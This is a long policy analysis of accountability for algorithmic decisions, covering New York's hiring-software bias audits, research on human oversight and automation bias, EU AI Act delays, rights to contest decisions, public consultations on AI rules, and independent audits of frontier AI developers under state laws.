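*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 155 students acted as job seekers in late 2023 and spent up to half an hour per employer looking for the required documents. They found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

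The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. One company said it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs, an effect of the law that wouldn't show up in a count of audits.

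A longer search found more audits but not many more employers. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and had collected 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

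### What a passing audit can hide

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in published audits, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may treat groups similarly, but employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, and the calculation can miss discrimination.

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Combining results from different jobs is one way this could happen, as an invented example shows:

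| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (women) |
| Office manager | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (men) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs, but an audit that combined them would report perfect equality.

Missing data can have a similar effect. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. It also selects 20 of another 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. If those 20 were all men and the 20 it rejected were all women, the true ratio would be 0.60. That is the worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often determine whether a tool passed or failed in the real audits, so a legal duty to publish the ratio doesn't ensure that it is reliable.

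### What official reviewers found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published an audit that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. The agency had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32.

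Enforcement relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none to DCWP when they published in 2024. The lack of known complaints is weak evidence that applicants were satisfied, because most couldn't have known whether the law covered the software that rejected them, and the hotline would probably have sent them to the wrong place.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns clients to expect tougher enforcement and advises them to list their automated hiring tools. Tougher enforcement should produce more audits, but it may not make the tools fairer.

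### Human reviewers who defer to the machine

Other laws require a person to oversee the software. Job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues valued human involvement far more than a bias audit, so these laws should suit them better. Whether the laws protect them depends on what the person overseeing the software does.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green compares these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. They miss the algorithm's mistakes and overrule it when it is right. Green adds that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift the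 blame for its errors to the official who was supposed to catch them.

Reviewers can make results worse even when they try hard. Suppose software is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer who can't tell which 10 are wrong overrules 10 at random. On average, she will correct one mistake and reverse nine correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. She improves accuracy only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules the software. If she approves everything, she adds her signature but accuracy stays at 90%.

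In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova gave 292 people an online prediction task in which they could take a recommendation from an algorithm or from an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, and others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it when they could adjust its recommendations. But human involvement, meant as a safeguard, made the final decisions less accurate overall, and participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. The participants weren't trained reviewers, though, and an official who makes the same kind of decision every day might do better.

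*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports less deference in three Dutch experiments on decisions about teachers' contracts. In the first, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert when other information contradicted the advice. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this but found that people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither extra deference to the algorithm nor a greater readiness to follow advice that matched stereotypes.

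Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were wary because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly relying on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If so, officials can oversee software better when they expect it to fail, but a law can't depend on a national scandal to keep them alert.

The evidence from hiring is more worrying. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with and without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, people favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases. Correcting the biased system would have protected applicants much more than having a fair-minded recruiter review its recommendations.

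Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. As AI becomes more accurate, human review will therefore lower accuracy in more tasks unless reviewers get better at spotting the AI's errors.

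Human oversight can work, however. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse use a risk score, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff knew what the caller had alleged, which was not an input to the model. A recruiter who sees only a score and a CV has no such extra information, so a law that requires human review may protect people in some workplaces but not in others.

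### Why the AI Act's main duties have not begun

The EU's AI Act will require both technical quality and human oversight of high-risk systems, which could avoid some of these failures. But these duties don't apply yet, unlike the bans that the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists:

| Part of the AI Act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original eight bans, including emotion recognition at work | Applied since February 2025 |
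| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Applied since 2 December 2026 |
| Most transparency duties | Applied since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | Delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records its 29 June vote on the change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the recruitment rules would have started. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's briefing, advises companies to use the extra time to assess their systems and fix gaps.

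One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. If a high-risk system meets the EU's official standards, regulators presume that it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission asked two standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A legal duty to make software accurate is hard to enforce until engineers and officials agree on how to measure accuracy, so unfinished technical work has delayed the rule that people prefer.

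In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same complaint about the delay, since applicants have to wait either way.

According to Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, high-risk systems already on the market before the new deadline stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using an old, unchanged screening tool in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Companies update software often, which may limit the problem, but people may argue about which updates count as significant.

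The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine, known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that awareness is enough, because over-reliance also depends on the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. For example, a recruiter who has 400 rejections to approve before lunch may rely too much on the system despite knowing about automation bias.

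### Complying on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a more general problem, symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the form of a rule without its intended effect. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that American civil rights law banned discrimination without making clear what employers had to do to comply. Many employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which could satisfy outsiders while leaving hiring and promotion much as before.

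Courts can accept an employer's policies and procedures as evidence that it obeyed the law without examining whether they worked. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) found that judges did this increasingly often in a study of 1,024 federal court opinions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999.

A bias audit on a careers page could easily play the same role. New York's case is slightly different because the employers Edelman studied weakened a demanding law, while an employer can comply fully with Local Law 144 and still use a biased tool.

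Employers can do more than comply symbolically. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Programmes that made particular staff or committees responsible for progress did the most to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while diversity training did little. An AI law might likewise achieve more by making a named manager responsible for how many qualified people the software rejects than by requiring another document.

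Paperwork can also help outsiders put pressure on a company. Wright, Gerchick and the Comptroller's staff could criticise New York's audits because the law required employers to publish them. A company that tests its software voluntarily can withhold the results or publish only the favourable ones, so technical safeguards can be symbolic too.

### Trust that a system hasn't earned

*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), Robert MacCoun's review of procedural justice research, warns that authorities can exploit people's trust in fair procedures. For example, an employer might send every rejected applicant a considerate explanation and the name of the person who reviewed the application. If the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends, applicants may feel better treated and complain less, and the employer has less reason to fix the software.

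New York's law could have unintentionally led people to trust hiring software more than the law's requirements justified. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage saying that companies had to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law never required. Nobody knows how many New Yorkers saw this coverage or changed their minds because of it.

One reply to MacCoun is that procedures expose errors as well as calm people down. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Colin Lecher, 2018) describes how Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Some lost many hours, and a legal aid group took the state to court. The case revealed that the software had mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that the state had missed and that affected hundreds of people.

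The people in Arkansas, however, knew they had lost something because a carer stopped coming, whereas a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know whether she should have got the job. MacCoun's warning therefore applies most strongly where people can't see the harm, since an unfair result is then less likely to make them question a procedure that seems fair.

Another reply is that more trust shouldn't be the goal. Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti (2026), whose argument Flanders and Nungsari summarise, prefer "calibrated" trust, which rests on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. By this standard, a good law should sometimes reduce trust. The Comptroller's findings gave New Yorkers a reason to rely less on the city's bias audits, so a fall in trust afterwards would have been a good sign about the public's judgement. To test such a law, researchers would have to check whether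 people trust software that performs well more than software that performs badly, not just whether average trust has risen.

### When a technical safeguard protects people better

Individual remedies help only the people who use them. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool wrongly rejects 300 of 1,000 qualified applicants. If a tenth of those 300 ask for a human review and reviewers reverse half of those rejections, the right to a review helps 15 people. A better model that wrongly rejects only 100 would help 200, including people who would never have complained. Even if all 300 asked for a review, reviewers would have to reverse two-thirds of the rejections to help as many people. Fixing the model helps most, compared with reviews, where few people know they have a reason to object.

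Fixing the software also protects people better when reviewers have no information that the software lacks, because they are then likely to copy its errors or add their own. The same is true when the harm is hard to undo. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison can prevent an injury, whereas a fine for the company comes after somebody has used the answer.

This holds only if the safeguard works and the company keeps it. The company might correct the wrong bias, or switch off an expensive filter when business is bad, and the people affected would have trouble finding out. A rule is the better protection when the company has little reason of its own to fix the problem, or when people disagree about what a fair result would be.

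For hiring software, the most protective rule might be one that legally requires a technical result. New York already makes employers measure impact ratios. It could also set a minimum ratio for each job and let inspectors rerun the calculations, though some employers would probably do no more than meet it.

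## Giving people a say and a right of appeal

A rejected job applicant can appeal the decision in her own case. She can also try to influence the rules that hiring software applies to everybody, for instance by answering a consultation or sitting on a citizens' panel. Both give her a voice, but an appeal helps only if somebody can reverse the decision, and taking part in a consultation or panel helps only if somebody might change the rules.

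### What European law lets people contest

Where Article 22 of the GDPR entitles an applicant to human intervention, it also entitles her to state her point of view. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains that there must still be suitable safeguards when a law, rather than her consent or a contract, authorises the automation.

Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by software, so an employer might try to avoid it by having a recruiter sign every rejection. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A job applicant could argue the same about a screening score that recruiters nearly always follow.

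Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions in one way, because it includes those that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. But it gives people less power over the decision:

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decision | Software alone | Software, or a person using its output |
| Which systems | Any, if the effect is legal or similarly significant | Most types of high-risk system, including recruitment software |
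| What a person can demand | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the decision | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Does anyone have to reconsider? | Yes, if the decision rests on consent or a contract | No |

A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already gives people a similar right to an explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

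It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The delay to the high-risk rules covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its original start date of August 2026 appears to stand. But the test for what counts as high-risk is in the postponed part, so an employer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until that test applies.

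Even a clear explanation may not help someone contest a decision. Suppose a bank tells a customer that it would have approved her loan if she earned €5,000 more. This is useful if the decision was right and she can find a better-paid job. If the bank recorded her salary incorrectly, she needs to know what figure it used. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, in which a person accepts the decision as correct and tries to get a different one, from contestability, in which she believes the decision was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that a person could use information about the model's uncertainty. If the customer learned that the model had been barely more confident in a refusal than in an approval, she would have a good reason to ask for a review.

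### What people want from an appeal

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues used a conjoint experiment to study how people want algorithmic decisions reviewed. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. Asked which process was fairest and why, they cited better odds of a favourable result, but also dignity and having someone understand their situation. Their answers support both the instrumental and the relational accounts of procedural justice.

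A later study, *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023), suggests that people may want a human reviewer because they expect a human to be easier to influence. It found that people who wanted more control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. An applicant who hopes to persuade a reviewer wants a more favorable result, but not necessarily a more accurate one. This could help explain why the job seekers in the hiring experiment valued an appeal just as much when the software made few mistakes.

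*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a right to contest a decision makes the process seem fairer. Each of 267 people read one version of a story in which a bank's software refuses a customer a loan. The versions differed in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human oversaw the software, and whether the customer could contest the decision or the way it was made.

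The right to contest the decision made the process seem fairer, and the explanation made people more satisfied with the information Kim got. Human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness or on satisfaction with the information. But in the hiring experiment, where people compared systems side by side, human involvement had one of the largest effects. People may want a human involved when they can choose between systems, and may see little value in an overseer who has already failed to stop a bank's refusal.

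Part of the benefit of the right to contest comes from how the researchers measured fairness. One of their seven questions asked whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and telling people about an appeal naturally raises the answer. The questions on voice and influence are more informative. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average answers were:

| | No right to contest | Kim can contest the decision | Kim can contest the decision-maker |
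|---|---|---|---|
| Kim has a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim has influence over the result | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Even when an appeal was available, people on average disagreed that Kim had a voice or any influence. They seem to have seen the appeal as a way to fix errors, run by the bank, in which Kim would still have little say.

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios had social media users respond to unfavourable moderation decisions, in which a platform removes or restricts content or accounts. None of the forms of appeal they tested improved people's sense of fairness, accountability, trust or control compared with no appeal at all. The title suggests that this is because users think the company will do what it likes even if they object. Kim's participants, by contrast, were judging a bank's refusal of someone else, and people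 may expect a bank to take an appeal more seriously.

### Who would complain or sue

A right of appeal also depends on people using it. Lawyers have worried that software might discourage people from appealing, because its decisions are hard to understand and it may not be clear whom to blame. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this with 5,000 Americans in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a study for RAND.

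Respondents read about a well-qualified applicant who didn't get a job, and then about an unemployed person who was falsely suspected of fraud and lost benefits they were entitled to. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned either AI or humans as the decision-maker, then asked respondents what they would do if it happened to them. The legal figures below cover only people who had called the process unfair.

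| | Job, AI | Job, human | Benefits, AI | Benefits, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the process unfair | 65.3% | 23.4% | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Of those, likely to complain or appeal | 48.5% | 46.0% | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| Of those, likely to sue | 24.6% | 27.5% | 43.4% | 41.0% |
| Of those, likely to join a class action | 48.0% | 41.7% | 61.1% | 55.8% |

Treyger and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't discourage legal action and may make people slightly more willing to take it. The difference in lawsuits was not statistically significant in either story.

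Their comparison probably understates the effect of AI. Far fewer people called the human's decision unfair, and those who did may have been unusually ready to object to anything. Counting everyone who read about the job avoids this problem. About 32% of those who read the AI version both called the decision unfair and said they would probably complain or appeal, compared with 11% of those who read the human version. These are intentions in an imaginary case, though, and fewer people might act on them in a real one, where suing means paying a lawyer.

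The study also suggests why people found the AI unfair. In the job story, 80% thought AI might not identify the best candidates, compared with 60% for human recruiters. The figures for possible bias against certain groups were much closer, at 55% for AI and 53% for recruiters. Improving the AI's accuracy might therefore have done more than correcting its bias to make an appeal seem unnecessary to these respondents.

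### England's exam grades in 2020

The best-known public revolt against an algorithm was over school grades. In spring 2020 the British government cancelled exams in England because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. Some teachers grade more generously than others, so Ofqual used a statistical model to keep grades consistent between schools and with earlier years.

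In larger groups, the model used the teachers' rankings but not their grades. For each school and subject, it first worked out what share of students should get each grade:

$$P = C + r(q - p)$$

Here $C$ is the share who got the grade at that school in recent years. The model used earlier exam results to predict the share who would get it among this year's students ($q$) and among the past ones ($p$), and $r$ is the share of this year's students who had such results. Suppose 10% of a school's students usually got an A in history, this year's group looked slightly stronger ($q$ = 16%, $p$ = 12%), and everyone had earlier results. The school would then get 14% As, or seven in a group of 50. The student whom teachers ranked eighth would get a B, however good her work was.

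On 13 August, Ofqual published the grades for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. About 39% were lower than the teachers' estimates. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they have more such classes. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual agreed to give students their teacher's grade, or the model's if it was higher.

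The right of appeal was narrow. Students couldn't appeal directly, and schools could appeal mainly over wrong data, procedural errors or evidence that past results were a poor guide to that year's group. Schools couldn't appeal just because they thought a student deserved a better grade. Two days before results came out, the education secretary promised appeals based on mock exams. Ofqual published the criteria for these appeals that Saturday and withdrew them within hours. Students could sit an exam in the autumn, but by then many university places would have been filled.

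Of Leventhal's six criteria for a fair procedure, the model did well on consistency but badly on correctability. A student could also reasonably doubt its accuracy, because her grade depended so much on earlier students at her school. An article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, asks whether a right to contest should cover only the data or also the use of an algorithm at all. Ofqual had allowed appeals about the data, but many students objected to the use of the model.

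Bad outcomes also explain much of the anger, since students lost university places. But grades overall hadn't fallen. About 28% of the model's A-level grades were an A or higher, compared with 25% in 2019. Students had lost out relative to their teachers' estimates, and that kind of disappointment is normal. Gill Wyness, an economist who studied university applicants from 2013 to 2015, found that 75% got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Those applicants didn't protest, perhaps because they had what Thibaut and Walker call process control, having sat the exams and had a chance to prove their teachers right.

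The comparison isn't perfect, because students know that predictions for university applications are optimistic, and in 2020 they could see that a model had overruled a teacher. The solution doesn't show how much the procedure mattered, because it both returned the decision to people who knew the students and raised the share of A grades or better to about 38%. We would know more if the government had replaced the model with a careful appeals process that left most grades unchanged.

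### An appeal body that the company pays for

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created a more elaborate appeals system. Its Oversight Board, which started taking cases in 2020, is a panel of lawyers, academics, journalists and others who review the company's decisions about posts. Meta funds it through a trust, which it gave $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. The money belongs to the trust, so Meta can't take it back if it dislikes a ruling, but the Board will eventually need more money.

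The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless following them would break the law. Meta still writes the rules, and it has to respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them. In 2021 the Board upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but criticised Meta for making it indefinite, and Meta then limited it to two years. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme without first consulting the Board, which later criticised the changes as hasty.

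The Board also hears very few cases. In 2022 users sent it nearly 1.3 million appeals and it published 12 decisions, about one for every 100,000 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in nine of the 12, which shows that Meta's funding doesn't make the Board obedient. That proportion isn't an estimate of how often Meta is wrong, because the Board picks difficult and important cases. For ordinary users, the platforms' own appeals processes matter more. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* describes concerning loopholes in those processes, based on the experiences of people such as activists and sex educators whose content or accounts had disappeared.

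Some evidence suggests that people respect expert panels. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 100 American Facebook users moderation decisions that supposedly came from paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. People considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithms or the juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* similarly found that getting their preferred outcome was the most consistent influence on perceived legitimacy among 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. So even a respected panel may do little to console the people it rules against.

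Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators certify independent bodies to settle disputes between users and platforms, and the platform normally pays the fee. These bodies can take ordinary cases and are more independent of any one company than Meta's Board is, but they have less power over each case because their decisions don't bind the platform.

### Choices in designing an appeal

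An appeal is useful only if it is decided in time. A student needs her corrected grade before the university fills its places, and a job applicant needs her review before the employer hires someone else. In Yurrita and colleagues' loan study, 47 of the 267 participants said that a process without humans could be fast, while 75 wanted more human involvement. An employer could offer both speed and human review by letting the software decide quickly and keeping the vacancy open for a few days for appeals.

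*How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes bringing in human experts only on appeal. Suppose an employer has 10,000 applications and can pay for 500 hours of human review. A recruiter who checked every decision would have three minutes for each, and would probably approve most of the software's recommendations. If 1,000 people appealed, she would have half an hour for each appeal, along with information from the applicant that the software didn't have. People who didn't appeal would get no human review, so the employer could use some of the hours to check a random sample of their rejections.

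People also need help to make a case. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 people about contesting algorithms in public services. The interviewees wanted help understanding and challenging the decision, and they wanted to know who was responsible for it. A letter that states the reasons, names the office in charge and gives a phone number for someone who can explain the form would meet much of this need at little cost.

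Finally, the reviewer needs the power to change the result and, ideally, to get the cause fixed. If one applicant shows that the software misreads foreign degrees, the employer should rerun every application with a foreign degree. The employer should also publish how many appeals succeed. A success rate near zero could mean that the software is rarely wrong or that reviewers approve whatever it decides, so outsiders would need to check some of the failed appeals to tell which.

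### Asking the public about the rules

An appeal usually takes the rules as given. AI companies and governments have also asked members of the public what the rules should be:

| Exercise | Who took part | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later adopted one of the principles |
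| OpenAI, collective alignment (2025) | More than 1,000 people worldwide | OpenAI revised parts of its rules for model behaviour |
| Meta, community forum on generative AI (2023) | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Meta said the results would inform its work |
| Belgian government, citizens' panel on AI (2024) | 60 people chosen at random | The panel gave its recommendations to policymakers |
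| Taiwanese government, online assembly (2024) | About 450 people | Parliament passed a law on fraudulent online advertising |

Anthropic's experiment concerned its chatbot's "constitution", a list of principles that the company uses in training. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, it invited people to propose principles on a website and vote on each other's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Software then sorted the voters into groups with similar opinions and looked for statements that appealed to every group. In simplified form, a statement's score is the product of the shares of each group that agree with it:

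$$\text{score} = a_1 \times a_2$$

Suppose 80% of voters are in one group and 20% in the other. If 95% of the large group and 20% of the small group support a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores only 0.19. A statement with 70% support in both groups ranks higher, with a score of 0.49. The method protects minorities from majority rule but risks favouring bland principles that nobody objects to.

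About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The experimental model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests than a comparison model trained on Anthropic's list, and was about as capable. Anthropic decided how much influence the public's list would have. It didn't replace its constitution with the public's, but in 2024 it added a principle from the project about respecting disability rights.

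OpenAI kept the same control. In early 2025 it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) then compared the views of over 1,000 people with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the document, and the company adopted changes where some disagreed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports 80% agreement and new guidelines on political content.

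Meta's forum used deliberative polling, a method from Stanford University. Participants answered a survey, read balanced briefing material, discussed it in small groups, questioned experts and then answered the survey again. Meta promised that the results would "inform" its work, which is too vague for an outsider to tell whether the forum changed anything.

Surveys like these have a more basic limit. Robertson (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences isn't enough for democratic control of algorithms. Somebody has to choose the questions, and a person who ranks two versions of an exam model can't say that she wants real exams. Discussions let people raise such objections, and so do workshops about a particular tool, such as those the British charity Nesta held on Magic Notes, which drafts social workers' notes from recordings of their meetings. A parent can say much more about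 who should check those notes than about AI in general.

Governments can turn public input into binding rules, but only if they ask early enough. Belgium's panel met between February and April 2024, after EU negotiators had already agreed on the main content of the AI Act. Taiwan's assembly met in March 2024, before the government had finished its law. Participants discussed scam advertisements, many of which used AI-generated celebrities, and supported making platforms verify their advertisers. That July, parliament passed a law that included this requirement. The government may have wanted it anyway, but participants could see their proposal in the law.

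### When nothing changes

Folger's research on voice showed that people can be angrier when they are consulted and then ignored than when they are never consulted. Someone who was never asked can assume that the company doesn't know what she thinks. If she takes the time to tell it and nothing changes, she may conclude that it knows and doesn't care.

Ofqual consulted the public on its grading plans in April 2020 and got more than 12,000 responses, but the consultation did not prevent the protests in August. In April, nobody could know whose grades would fall. People may support consistency between schools and still feel cheated when they lose a place to study medicine because of it.

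From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30% of active users took part. In 2012 it proposed abolishing the votes. About 88% of the 669,000 people who voted were against the proposal, but Facebook had around a billion users by then, so a binding result needed about 300 million voters, and the company abolished the votes.

An organisation can reduce this risk by saying at the start which decisions are still open and who will make them, and by explaining why it accepted or rejected each recommendation. If it isn't prepared to change anything, it can run an ordinary opinion survey, which doesn't lead people to expect a say.

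## Making outside checks on AI companies believable

Members of the public can help decide how much danger from AI is acceptable, but they can't test whether a new model stays within that limit, so they have to rely on its developer. The companies that train the most powerful models, known as frontier developers, know the most about what those models can do, but they also make more money if they release them sooner. Outsiders therefore have good reason to doubt their safety claims and hardly any way to check them.

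An outside check can reduce this problem in four ways:

- Independence: the checker gains nothing from a favourable result, so it has less reason than the company to overlook a danger.
- Publicity: other experts can look for mistakes in the check, and everybody can see whether the company ignored it.
- Power to act: somebody can demand documents, order changes or stop a release.
- Consequences: a company that lies or breaks its promises pays for it, which gives it a reason to behave when nobody is looking.

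Outside checks on AI companies work best when they combine independent experts, public reports, ways to detect violations, and fines. An independent expert can't reassure the public if the report stays secret, and a heavy fine won't deter a company if nobody can catch it breaking the rules.

### Three state laws

In the United States, the main legal rules for frontier developers come from California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because the developers operate in those states as well as the rest of the country. The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

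The table uses the text of that law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For the other two states, it relies on The Paypers' news report *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
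| Must the company publish a safety framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must it have a yearly independent audit? | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Illinois does the most to keep auditors independent. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient.

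*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment might achieve less by itself. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model.

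A September 2026 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists makes a similar proposal for AI, calling for a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them and assign them to companies. The memo is listed alongside *Americans Would Trust AI More if Policies Ensuring Fairness Were Implemented* (Langevin, Siegel Singh and colleagues, 2026).

In Illinois, a company has 30 days after receiving the audit to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials are entitled to see the report on request, also with redactions.

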